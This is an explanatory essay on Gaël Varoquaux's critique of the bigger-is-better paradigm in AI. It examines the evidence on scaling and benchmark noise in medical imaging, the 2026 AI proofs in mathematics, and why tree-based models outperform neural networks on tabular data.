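# Gaël Varoquaux's critique of the bigger-is-better paradigm in AI

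## Gaël Varoquaux and the claim that bigger AI is better

Gaël Varoquaux is a French researcher in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. He is a research director at Inria, France's national computer science institute, and a co-founder of scikit-learn, a free software library for data analysis. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker argued that researchers overvalue large systems, and that the race to build them wastes energy and money, narrows the science and concentrates power in a few companies.

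### Career and interests

Varoquaux came to AI from physics. In 2005 he began a doctorate under Alain Aspect, who later won a Nobel Prize, on cooling atoms and using them to measure gravitational fields. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *Gaël Varoquaux* (2023), software problems during his thesis turned him towards machine learning. He received the degree in 2008, according to the dates in Academia Europaea's *Gael Varoquaux*, and joined Inria the same year to work on brain imaging. There he modelled the activity of the resting brain, and in a later post at INSERM, the French medical research institute, he tried to predict mental deficits after a stroke. Such medical data are often scarce, and a large model trained on few patients can easily memorise them without learning anything that applies to new patients. Since 2022 he has led Soda, an Inria team of about 25 people who apply machine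 learning to health and the social sciences, much of it on data in tables.

David Cournapeau started scikit-learn in 2007 as a Google Summer of Code project, under a programme that pays students to write open-source software. In 2010 Varoquaux and three Inria colleagues, Fabian Pedregosa, Alexandre Gramfort and Vincent Michel, took over leadership and made the first public release, according to scikit-learn's *About us* page. Varoquaux is still one of its maintainers. The library offers well-established statistical methods, such as linear models and decision trees, through one simple interface, and most of them run on an ordinary computer. Varoquaux told Université Paris-Saclay that he had in mind users who are "competent but in a hurry".

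In 2023 Inria spun off a company, Probabl, to develop scikit-learn further. All the core maintainers on Inria's payroll joined as co-founders, and Probabl is now the project's main source of money, according to scikit-learn's *Institutional support*. In *Promoting open source from inria to probabl* (June 2024), Varoquaux described a business plan that combines paid support and services with extra features for large organisations, such as access control. He also declared his own interests: he gave Probabl 10% of his time, drew no pay from it, and held one of the smallest founders' shares. In October 2025, Wolf (2025) reported that investors had put €13 million into the company. Varoquaux became its chief science officer in January 2026, as he announced in *Stepping up as probabl's CSO to supercharge scikit-learn and its ecosystem* (2026).

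So he has a financial stake in the question. Probabl's business rests on scikit-learn, the kind of small-model software that his argument favours. Probabl would lose customers if companies came to believe that only very large models were worth paying for. He had been building such tools for fourteen years before the paper appeared, and he probably held this view before he owned shares in the company. Still, his stake is a good reason to judge the argument on its evidence and not on his standing in the field.

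### What "scale" means

A neural network, the kind of program behind most of today's well-known AI systems, is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the output is, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this millions of times or more. Running the trained network on a new input is called inference. The amount of arithmetic that training or inference takes is called compute. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, usually with known answers.

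The 2012 network now called AlexNet, after its first author, shows all of these at a size that is easy to picture. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million parameters, which would take up 120 megabytes at two bytes each, a common format today. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that also suit this arithmetic. The benchmark was an annual image-recognition contest, which counted an entry as wrong on an image if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. A variant of AlexNet was wrong on 15.3% of the test images, and the runner-up on 26.2%.

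Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute, and the three tend to rise together. Varoquaux and his co-authors estimated how fast parameter counts grew from 2018 to 2024 by fitting a trend to the logarithm of model size. Among highly cited models, the largest (those at the 95th percentile) doubled their parameter count every 5.3 months, which is a factor of about 4.8 each year and 110 over three years. The average model doubled every 7.1 months. Developers do not publish every figure, and the researchers filled many gaps by statistical estimation, so these doubling times are approximate, but the upward trend is not in doubt.

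### From AlexNet to "The Bitter Lesson"

The bigger-is-better view is that larger AI systems are more capable, valuable and scientifically interesting. It combines a prediction that more scale will bring better results with a norm that work at the largest scale deserves the most attention, money and prestige. A person can accept the prediction and reject the norm, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing them.

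Varoquaux and his co-authors trace the view that bigger AI is better to AlexNet. In the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available", but their measurements give a more mixed picture. The network's top-five error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a version with half as many filters in each image-processing layer, though they noted that this comparison understates the effect of size because the smaller network kept more than half of the parameters. A modest change to how neighbouring units compete also lowered the error by 1.2 points, without enlarging the network. A simpler type of artificial neuron made a test network learn six times faster, and they wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without that speed. The effects of scale and ingenuity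 are hard to separate here, because some of the ingenuity went into making large networks practical to train.

The most influential case for computation came seven years later from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) started from the price of computing, which had fallen exponentially for decades. A researcher planning a single project treats the available computing power as fixed, so the obvious way to do better is to build in human knowledge of the subject. In the short term this always helps. But over a period only slightly longer than the project, far more computing power becomes available. Methods that can use it, above all search and learning, overtake the hand-crafted ones, whose built-in knowledge has become an obstacle.

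Sutton supported this with examples. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Research on Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with the addition of learning by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

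Sutton's position is stronger than the slogan "bigger is better". He expects the specialised method to win at first, so a small, tailored model that beats a large general one today is not evidence against him. To answer him, a critic has to show that the advantage lasts as computing power grows, or that the growth itself will stop. The weak point in his argument is his choice of cases. He picked prominent successes and did not count the times researchers applied more computation and gained little. How much structure to build in is also a matter of degree, and some remains in his own example of vision. He allowed that modern networks keep the notion of convolution, in which the network applies the same small filter all over an image. Krizhevsky and colleagues had defended that design because it makes "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images".

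A week after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *A Better Lesson* that it matched the thinking of many newcomers to AI, who would rather put massive computing power into learning networks than design specialised structures.

Varoquaux and his co-authors call Sutton's lesson "partly incorrect" on economic grounds. They argue that AI compute has grown mostly because developers spend more and more on it, and much less because each operation has become cheaper. They point out that the price of a gigabyte of memory has barely changed in a decade, while the largest models have kept doubling in size. Sutton's main conclusion survives this objection, since general methods could still win with expensive computing power, but his claim that more will "inevitably" become available is weaker. Falling prices would give everyone more computing power over time, whereas growth through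 spending is limited to those who can pay and ends when they stop.

### The paper's argument

Varoquaux wrote the paper with Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker. Luccioni, then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had measured the energy use and carbon emissions of AI systems. Whittaker, of the messaging service Signal, had written about academic AI research's dependence on large technology companies. They posted the first version in September 2024 and a revision in March 2025. The final version, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025), appeared at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The revision covered newer events, such as the release of DeepSeek-V3, a very large Chinese language model whose developers stressed its low costs. They also changed the abstract to say that compute demands grow faster than performance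 "despite efficiency improvements".

Their argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Scale is not the main driver of better performance. The design of a model and the way its developers train it also matter a great deal, and on many benchmarks scores flatten as models grow.
2. Many valuable problems do not need large models. The authors draw examples from health, education, robotics and business.
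3. The costs of scale grow faster than its benefits. Besides money and energy, the authors count the harm done by training sets too large for anyone to inspect, and by the incentive to collect ever more personal data.
4. Scale concentrates power, because only a few companies can afford the hardware and everyone else has to rent it from them.
5. Researchers should therefore change what they reward.

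Even if larger models did explain most recent progress, their energy use and the concentration of power would remain, and researchers might still have good reason to reward efficiency. The conclusion could therefore hold without that premise, but it depends on the assumption that researchers' habits steer the field. The authors hold that the fixation on scale arose from norms within the scientific community. But they also describe companies with strong commercial motives, among them OpenAI and its partners, who in early 2025 announced plans for more than $100 billion of AI infrastructure. New rules for judging conference papers would do little to change such plans.

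Varoquaux and his co-authors propose three norms. First, researchers should value work on small systems, including questions that matter at any size, such as how to tell when a model is unsure of its answer, and they should compare every large system with a simpler one. Second, they should report a model's size and the compute, energy and memory it needs for training and inference. Third, reviewers, the scientists who decide which papers a conference accepts, should not demand further experiments that need more resources than those already done. For example, one reviewer of a paper on the reliability of models' confidence estimates wondered whether the problem it studied "would vanish as the data and model become larger", and asked for a demonstration. A university laboratory may be unable to meet such a request.

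To make the norms measurable, Varoquaux and his co-authors suggest plotting models by task performance and by the computing resources they use. The best models form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model matches or beats them on both. They say that reaching a higher score with more resources is the kind of progress that makes headlines, and they ask the field to also celebrate reaching the same score with fewer. Varoquaux went further on his own blog in January 2026, where he called resource-intensive progress "the easy route to task performance" and denied that it brings the most value.

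### Two readings

The paper makes a stronger claim in its abstract than in its introduction. In the abstract, the authors write that they "refute" the assumptions that increased scale drives improvements in performance and that all interesting problems in AI require large models. In the introduction, they grant that scale has improved benchmark results on many tasks, and they describe their thesis as "not that scale isn't useful, in some cases", but that it gets too much attention at the expense of other research. This concession was in the paper from the start, since TechTalks' *The (not so) hidden costs of AI's "Bigger is Better" paradigm* (2024) quoted it within weeks of the first version.

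One of the two assumptions is also much easier to refute than the other. A single useful small model is enough to refute the idea that all interesting problems need large ones, and few people would defend that idea as worded. Refuting the idea that scale drives performance would require showing that scale contributes little, but the heading of the paper's section on the subject is a much milder claim, roughly that scale is one of many factors that matter.

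On a moderate reading, scale helps, but it explains less of AI's progress than the field assumes, and researchers give it more attention and money than its results justify. This is the reading to test because Varoquaux and his coauthors say it is their argument, and because it could turn out to be false. It would fail if scale accounted for most of the gains on the problems people care about, or if small systems had little left to offer once large ones became cheap enough to use everywhere.

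## Whether larger models explain better performance

On the moderate reading of the paper, scale has helped AI but explains less of its progress than researchers assume. Varoquaux and colleagues support this by measuring how fast models grew and plotting benchmark scores, which level off as models get larger. In *2025 highlights*, Varoquaux (2026) later summed up the result more cautiously than the paper's abstract does, writing that "scale does not always bring benefit". This falls well short of refuting the idea that scale drives performance.

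### How fast models have grown

The doubling times of 5.3 months for the largest models and 7.1 months for the average model are based on data from Epoch, a research group that keeps a database of notable AI systems. Varoquaux and his co-authors fitted lines to the data on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line and the slope gives the doubling time. They used ordinary least squares for the average model. For the largest models, they used quantile regression to place the line so that about 95% of models lie below it.

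Large models doubled in size every 5.3 months, which means they grew by a factor of 4.8 a year, while the average model grew by a factor of 3.2. Varoquaux and his co-authors calculated that ten years at the faster rate would make large models 6.5 million times bigger. Nobody could build such models, so the trend had to slow at some point. The paper calls the growth "super-exponential", which would mean that the doubling time was getting shorter, but a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes a constant doubling time and cannot show this.

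Growth has probably slowed since 2024, although the leading American developers rarely publish parameter counts, so the evidence is indirect. DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion parameters at the end of 2024. Two more years of growth at 4.8 times a year would give a model of about 15 trillion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). With 10^26 operations, a network that used all 15 trillion parameters on every token could therefore train on only about 1.1 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. This suggests that those Claude models are probably much smaller than the old trend implies. The inference is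 not conclusive, because many recent networks, including V3, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and their total size can grow with little extra compute.

### Scores that level off

To find out how much added size improved performance, Varoquaux and his co-authors collected results from six benchmarks. The tasks were outlining organs in abdominal scans, detecting objects in photographs, labeling every part of a scene, predicting values in tables, turning texts into embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning), and answering questions about text. The researchers plotted each model's score against its memory use or, for tables, its running time.

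They wanted to know how well the best model of each size performs, but there were too few models to estimate that reliably. Instead, they fitted a curve to the 75th percentile, the score that about three-quarters of the models at a given size fall below. The curve is a cubic polynomial, so it can bend, and they estimated its uncertainty by refitting it to random resamples of the data. On many of the tasks, the curve rises at first and then flattens as model size increases.

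Size also poorly predicts an individual model's score. On a public leaderboard of language models, the authors report that scores vary as much among models of similar size as between models of different sizes. They did not show this for the other five benchmarks. Still, the leaderboard result is good evidence that something besides size matters, and the authors suggest what it might be. The text-embedding model E5 did very well because its developers curated the data and trained it to tell related texts from unrelated ones. On tabular data, decision-tree methods beat neural networks with a fraction of the computation.

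The plots are weaker evidence that size matters little. A leaderboard mixes old and new models, and if recent small models were trained with better methods than older large ones, the curve will look flatter than it would among models of one generation. The variation within a size class has the same problem. Suppose that doubling a model's size reliably adds three points and that differences in training shift scores by twenty. Models of the same size would then differ widely, but doubling the size would still help every model. To measure the effect of size, researchers have to vary it while holding the training method fixed, and public leaderboards do not do that.

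### Why a flattening score can mislead

The main objection is that no model can score above 100%, so a curve of scores has to flatten as it nears the top, even if scaling works as well as ever. If each tenfold rise in compute halves the error rate, a model that starts with 40% errors will go to 20%, 10% and 5%, and its score will rise by 20 points, then 10, then 5. On a plot this looks like saturation, although every tenfold rise had the same proportional effect.

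The more useful description depends on the task. Many tasks have a long series of steps, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting twenty in a row right.

| Compute | Errors per step | Gain in single-step score | Success on 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | | 0.004% |
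| 10 | 20% | 20 points | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 points | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5 points | 36% |

The gains shrink on the single-step score but grow on the twenty-step score. Someone who needs a model to label photographs could reasonably stop at the second or third row, but someone who needs a long program or a proof would want to go further.

The objection does not refute all the evidence. A curve can also flatten far below 100%, because the benchmark contains mistakes or because the models lack something that size cannot provide. Even in the example, the last five points took ten times as much compute as the previous ten. Varoquaux and his co-authors cite an estimate by Neil Thompson and colleagues, based on 1,527 research papers, that reaching a 5% error rate on the image benchmark ImageNet would take 567 times more compute. This is a strong argument that further gains require far more compute,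 but it assumes that enough additional compute would bring the improvement.

### Parameters, compute and algorithms

The best-known measurements of scaling avoid the ceiling problem by using loss, a penalty that is larger the less probability a model gave to the word that actually came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and found that loss fell along a power law. In their fit for compute, loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference within a wide range.

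Both sides can cite this law. Loss kept falling with scale as far as the researchers could test, but at that exponent, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Much of the dispute over "diminishing returns" is about how to describe this curve. The law assumes a fixed method, so it doesn't measure how much of the field's progress came from changing the method.

Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model of 70 billion parameters with about the same compute as an earlier model of 280 billion, but on over four times as much text. The smaller model did better on most of their tests. This is clear evidence against judging a model by its parameter count, but not against the value of compute, because both models used about the same amount. Most of the saturation plots have the same limitation,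 because they show memory, which reflects the number of parameters, and leave out training time.

Sara Hooker's essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) goes further by also questioning the role of compute. She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance has become uncertain, and points to small recent models that outperform much larger older ones. Her argument fits the spread on the leaderboards. However, developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so part of the small model's performance comes from compute used for the large model.

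In the December 2026 statement, Jared Kaplan, the first author of the scaling laws paper, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Some of the Claude models that Anthropic trained with under 10^26 operations advanced the state of the art. If he is right, better methods have recently contributed more than larger training runs, which is close to what Varoquaux and his co-authors claimed. But 10^26 operations is still tens of millions of times what AlexNet's two graphics processors could have done in six days. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, many of them expensive, so a laboratory with little compute may fall behind on algorithms as well.

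Developers can also use compute after training, by letting a model work longer on each question. This has become a major source of improvement without changing the parameter count, so the claim that parameters alone do not explain progress is now well supported. Neither the plots nor Kaplan's statement establishes the much stronger claim that compute does not explain progress.

### Comparing models on a frontier

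Varoquaux and his co-authors propose using a Pareto frontier, which keeps performance and resource use as separate measures. In a hypothetical example, model A scores 80% and needs 2 gigabytes of memory, model B scores 88% and needs 20, and model C scores 78% and needs 10. A beats C on both measures, so C is off the frontier. A and B are on it because B is more accurate and A needs less memory, and the choice between them depends on how serious a mistake would be for the user.

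A laboratory could now improve on B in two ways. It could build a 100-gigabyte model that scores 90%, which would probably attract attention as a new record. Or it could build a 5-gigabyte model that scores 88%, which would not set a record, but would push B off the frontier and let many more people run a model of that quality.

Drawing the same plot once a year would test the premise better than the saturation curves do. If a year later the best 20-gigabyte model scores 92% and the best 100-gigabyte model 94%, then four of the six points gained over B came at constant size and two with greater size. The result would still depend on which resource is plotted. A model that needs little memory may have taken enormous compute to train, and one that takes little compute to train may need hours of computation for each answer. If researchers reported memory, training compute and compute per answer,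 as Varoquaux and his coauthors ask, anyone could draw the plot for each.

### Reasoning, reciting and games

In their section on benchmarks, Varoquaux and his co-authors call general intelligence an "ill-defined, illusory, and unattainable goal", but they give little argument that it is unattainable. They cite research showing that models exploit shortcuts in tests of mathematical reasoning, which is a reason to distrust the tests but doesn't show that the ability is impossible. If the goal is ill-defined, it is also hard to show that it is unattainable.

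Varoquaux has been more careful in the columns he writes for *Les Echos*, a French business newspaper, and republishes on his website. In an early one, *Do AIs reason or recite?*, he observed that chatbots often lacked logic despite seeming intelligent, and described a debate over whether they reason or repeat fragments of text memorised from the internet.

Varoquaux returned to the question in June 2025 with some small experiments, described in *AIs that break down questions reason better*. He gave chatbots the old riddle of the man who must ferry a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river. They solved it, along with a version that used a wolf, a lamb and hay. He pointed out that this proved little, since a model could solve the new version by analogy with the old one. At tic-tac-toe, most played very badly, and some claimed to have won after losing. With the "reasoning" option switched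 on, they became unbeatable.

He explained that a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. ChatGPT miscounted the Ls in "LOLLAPALOUZA", a deliberate misspelling, but got it right when he told it to spell out the word first. The developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, taught it to produce such steps by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. Varoquaux conceded that reasoning models are more capable, but he maintained that they still work by analogy, which they use to sketch a plan before handling each easier part. He also compared using such a model for tic-tac-toe to crushing a fly with a sledgehammer, since programmers have known for decades how to write a small program that plays it perfectly.

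This example only partly supports the argument about scale. The improvement came from a new training method, as his premise would suggest, and a model can get it without more parameters. But the longer answers take more compute. In July 2025 he made a similar point about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. He wrote that they open new possibilities but also greatly increase computing costs, because they work through many sub-tasks.

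In February 2025, Varoquaux made his most specific prediction in *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?*, arguing that a system trained to imitate people will find it hard to surpass them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, avoided this limit by playing tens of millions of games against itself and learning from the wins. This method works only where a computer can try things quickly and check the outcome, and he thought games were so far the only domain of true superintelligence.

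He suggested that mathematics might be next. A language model proposes steps of a proof, a separate program discards the invalid ones, and the model learns from the rest. DeepMind's AlphaProof had already reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad this way. He wrote that further progress "may eventually lead to" superintelligence in mathematics, but that general superintelligence was still far off because most real-life problems have no such check.

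### The proofs of 2026

The mathematical part of this prediction held up well, and sooner than "eventually" suggests. By mid-2025 models had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026 Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) still reported no "world-beating breakthrough", though some AI results matched those in professional journals. A month later an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed that arrangements resembling a square grid gave the most pairs. In July, Fortune reported that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about when one can reverse a system of polynomial equations.

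Gastineau (2026) reported in *Maths et IA* that by November the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had solved hundreds of problems within a few weeks, some of which had been open for centuries.

These results are evidence against the idea that language models only recite. Nobody had written down a disproof of the Erdős conjecture for a model to memorise. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the experts who checked the argument were struck by the AI's patience and focus, and noted that people had mostly tried to prove the conjecture rather than disprove it. They saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so they could judge the proof better than how the model had found it. In *Will Intellectual Bulldozers Solve Math?*, Varoquaux wrote that the AI had succeeded where the best human minds had failed for decades. He called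 it a feat that should make people rethink what AI changes about their professions, well beyond mathematics.

The proofs make "unattainable" harder to defend, though they do not show that general intelligence is attainable, since Varoquaux expected AI to excel in fields like mathematics. According to Stuff, the model that disproved the Erdős conjecture was general-purpose, not specialised for mathematics. In Varoquaux's 2025 account, a proof checker filters the model's steps, but here the model produced an argument that human experts then verified. It could apply whatever it learned from training on checkable problems to a research question whose answer nobody knew. The main uncertainty now is how far such skills carry over to work without clear right answers, which the paper's remark does not address.

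It is also unclear how much of this success is due to scale. The companies behind it have some of the largest computing budgets in the world, as one would expect from Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". Computation at the time of use also helped. Scientific American reported that, for one proof, researchers had many AIs work together and told them to spend at least eight hours before giving up.

Yet a single proof can be cheap. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which it said there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that each solution cost under $2,000 in tokens, according to the company, but that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The figure also excludes the cost of training the model, so a university could afford to use such a system but not to build one.

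### Whose ideas

Varoquaux's remaining dispute with the companies is partly about where the ideas come from. In *How much plagiarism is there in the mathematical genius of big AI?*, he accepted that OpenAI's systems were solving famous problems one after another. But he reported that researchers recognised their own unfinished work in the solutions, after exploring it with these same tools, and he asked how an idea gets from a conversation into a discovery.

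Other critics have made related complaints about credit. One of the ten August results concerned the soficity problem, the question of whether finite structures can approximate every group, a basic object of algebra. The key step in the AI's argument combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio argued that those papers show people had not been stuck. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nonetheless called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". The mathematician Stephen Miller was deeply impressed by one of the ten results, but wrote in *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* (2026) that the company seriously underperformed in crediting earlier work.

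The protests grew in the autumn. Clavey (2026), in *OpenAI accusée de mauvaises pratiques scientifiques pour résoudre un problème de maths*, reported that OpenAI was accused of bad scientific practice after announcing a solution in parallel with a competing announcement. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, condemned what they saw as scientific parasitism (Manach, 2026, *L’IA menace la pratique scientifique, déplorent des milliers de mathématiciens*). In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, and a new group, the Association for Human Mathematics, asked colleagues to stop working with the company (Lausson, 2026, *« Ce n'est pas une démonstration d'érudition, mais de force »*).

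Missing citations are a fault in the write-up but don't make the proofs less valid. Varoquaux's question is harder to settle because the companies hold the records of what users typed and what the models trained on. The answer also affects the premise about scale. If unpublished ideas from conversations did reach the models, part of their success came from access to the work of very many mathematicians, and a small laboratory with an equally good algorithm would have lacked that access.

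## Benchmark errors and the case of tabular data

The paper's second premise is that many valuable problems do not need large models. Testing this requires comparing small and large models on the same task, and these comparisons mislead when scores are noisy. Varoquaux wrote of a study he had worked on in 2021 that "solid benchmarks are harder than they seem". His work on evaluation errors predates his critique of scale and also applies to the evidence for that critique.

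### How much a score can vary

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much scores vary with the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the random starting values of the parameters, the order of the examples and the split of the data into training and test sets. The researchers used five tasks, two with images, two with text and one with protein fragments. They varied one choice at a time, 200 times each, and held the rest fixed. The data split caused the most variance. Random starting values, which researchers most often vary when they repeat an experiment, generally caused less than half as much. The total variation was of the same order as the gap between one published record and the next.

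Much of this noise comes from the limited size of the test set. If a model gets 90% of 200 test cases right, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 4.2 percentage points either way. With 10,000 test cases it is 0.6 points. A second model that scores 92% on the small test has given only four more correct answers. Because both models were tested on the same cases, the comparison depends only on the cases that exactly one of them got right. Suppose there are 20 of these, and the second model got 12 right and the first got 8. If the models were equally accurate, the second would get 12 or more of the 20 about a quarter of the time by chance. In the same proportions, 10,000 test cases would give a split of 600 to 400, which would almost never happen by chance.

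Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often researchers would draw the wrong conclusion. Many researchers run each method once and accept the new one if its lead is as large as a typical published improvement. In the simulations, this common practice accepted a method that was no better about 10% of the time and missed a real improvement about 75% of the time. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison on many random splits of the data and counting how often the new method wins. With a threshold of 75% wins, the error rates fell to about 5% and 30%.

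Repeating experiments takes compute, which is in tension with the later critique of scale. Varoquaux and colleagues cite this 2021 study when they list the norms that push experiments beyond a university laboratory's budget. The study offers a partial solution. Tuning a method's settings again for each of 100 repetitions took 1,070 hours, while tuning them once and then varying everything else took 21 hours and gave a nearly as reliable result.

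### Medical imaging

Medical test sets are often small, so the problem is worse there. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, examined eight contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions. Kaggle scores each entry on a public test set during the contest and on a private one at the end. Varoquaux and Cheplygina used the spread of the differences between the two scores to measure the noise in the evaluation, and compared it with the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10%.

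In five of the eight contests, the noise was larger than the lead. In a sixth, on collapsed lungs, scores fell by more than the lead from the public test to the private one, a sign that teams had fitted their models to the public test. Only two contests had a winner clearly better than the entry at the top-10% mark.

A later study by some of the same researchers suggests that published papers have the same weakness. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference. More than 80% claimed to beat earlier methods, typically by about one percentage point. The median test set had 500 images for classification (assigning a label to an image) and 62 for segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour). From these figures, the researchers estimated the probability that each claimed winner was not really better. This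 probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers, which is more telling because a 6% chance of error would not discredit a paper. The researchers had to estimate from other datasets how often two models succeed on the same images, but the conclusion held across a range of values.

Larger test sets would reduce this noise but would not correct bias in the data. Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe chest X-rays in which some patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place. A model can score well by detecting the drain but fail on undiagnosed patients, who do not have one yet. In other studies, scans of the same person appear in both the training and test sets, so a model can recognise the patient instead of the disease.

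Varoquaux and Cheplygina also looked at whether more data had improved the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Across 478 studies, those with more patients tended to report lower accuracy. This does not show that extra data harms a model, because small studies produce more flukes, journals favour good results, and large groups of patients are more varied and so harder to classify. Later studies did better than earlier ones on large groups, which suggests that methods improved. They also wrote that medical imaging may need significantly larger datasets.

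### What a benchmark leaves out

In the 2024 paper, Varoquaux and colleagues add three complaints about benchmarks. The first is contamination. Developers train large models on text from the internet, which often includes the test questions and their answers, and a model that has memorised an answer gets credit for working it out. Outsiders usually cannot check for this, because companies rarely release their training data. The second is that a single number such as accuracy ignores other qualities that matter in use, including robustness to unusual inputs and the cost of running the model. The third is that researchers designed many benchmarks to compare methods, so a high rank is weak evidence that a model suits a particular hospital or business.

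The heading of that part of the paper makes the stronger claim that unrepresentative benchmarks "show outsize benefits from scale". Contamination could have this effect, since larger models can memorise more. But the paper doesn't estimate how much of the large models' advantage would disappear on clean and realistic tests. Noise can also hide a large model's real advantage as easily as it can create a false one.

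### Simple models in health care

Varoquaux and colleagues rely mainly on published applications for the premise itself. One study tried to predict which epilepsy patients would still have seizures after surgery. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, did as well as boosted decision trees and deep learning (neural networks with many layers). A well-known 2018 paper reported strong results for deep learning on electronic health records, but its appendices show that logistic regression did equally well. In a 2021 benchmark on such records, deep learning did worse than simpler methods. Varoquaux and colleagues also describe a household robot that could serve dishes and used an image network of just 11 million parameters.

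These examples are weak support for a claim about many problems, because the authors chose them and did not report how many applications they had passed over. Sutton's list of victories for computation has the same flaw. Varoquaux and Cheplygina themselves warn that failing to find a significant difference does not prove that there is none. With a few hundred patients, a study could miss a three-point advantage for a deep network. The networks in the medical examples were also small by current standards, so their failure to beat logistic regression is little evidence about today's largest models.

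The paper also cites industry surveys in which linear and tree-based models are the most widely used. These surveys are broader evidence of what companies find useful, although habit and cost, as well as accuracy, influence which models they choose. A better test would fix the rules for choosing datasets in advance and then run every method on all the chosen datasets. Varoquaux had already helped carry out such a test on tabular data.

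### Why trees won on tables

A hospital's table might have one row per patient and columns for age, blood pressure, postcode and whether the patient returned within a month. The task is to predict the last column for new patients. A decision tree does this through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is over 65. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, while gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. XGBoost and CatBoost are popular programs for gradient boosting.

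In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared three tree-based methods with four kinds of neural network on 45 datasets. They chose real data with columns of different kinds and, with one slight exception, at least 3,000 rows. In the main comparison, they trained on at most 10,000 rows. They also tried about 400 random combinations per dataset of the settings chosen before training, such as the number of trees or layers, so that no method would lose for lack of tuning.

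Tree-based models outperformed neural networks at every tuning budget and usually took less time per trial. Most of the gap remained on tables that contained only numbers, even though categorical columns, such as job titles, were a common explanation for the networks' difficulties.

To find out why, the researchers altered the data and watched how the gap changed. They identified three properties of tables that favour trees:

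- **Abrupt changes.** A benefit may stop at an income of €20,000, so that people earning €19,900 and €20,100 get different outcomes. A tree can represent this with one question, while a network tends to draw a gradual slope. When the researchers smoothed out such jumps in the training data, the trees lost accuracy and the networks barely changed.
- **Useless columns.** A patient's file number does not help to predict a return to hospital. A tree can simply leave it out of its questions, but a basic network has to learn to ignore it. Adding columns of random numbers hurt basic networks more than trees.
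- **Meaningful columns.** Age and weight each mean something separately. Suppose someone replaces them with two mixtures, 0.8 × age + 0.6 × weight and 0.8 × weight − 0.6 × age. No information is lost, but "over 65" is no longer a single question. A basic network learns equally well from either version. When the researchers mixed all the columns in this way, the ranking reversed and the networks beat the trees.

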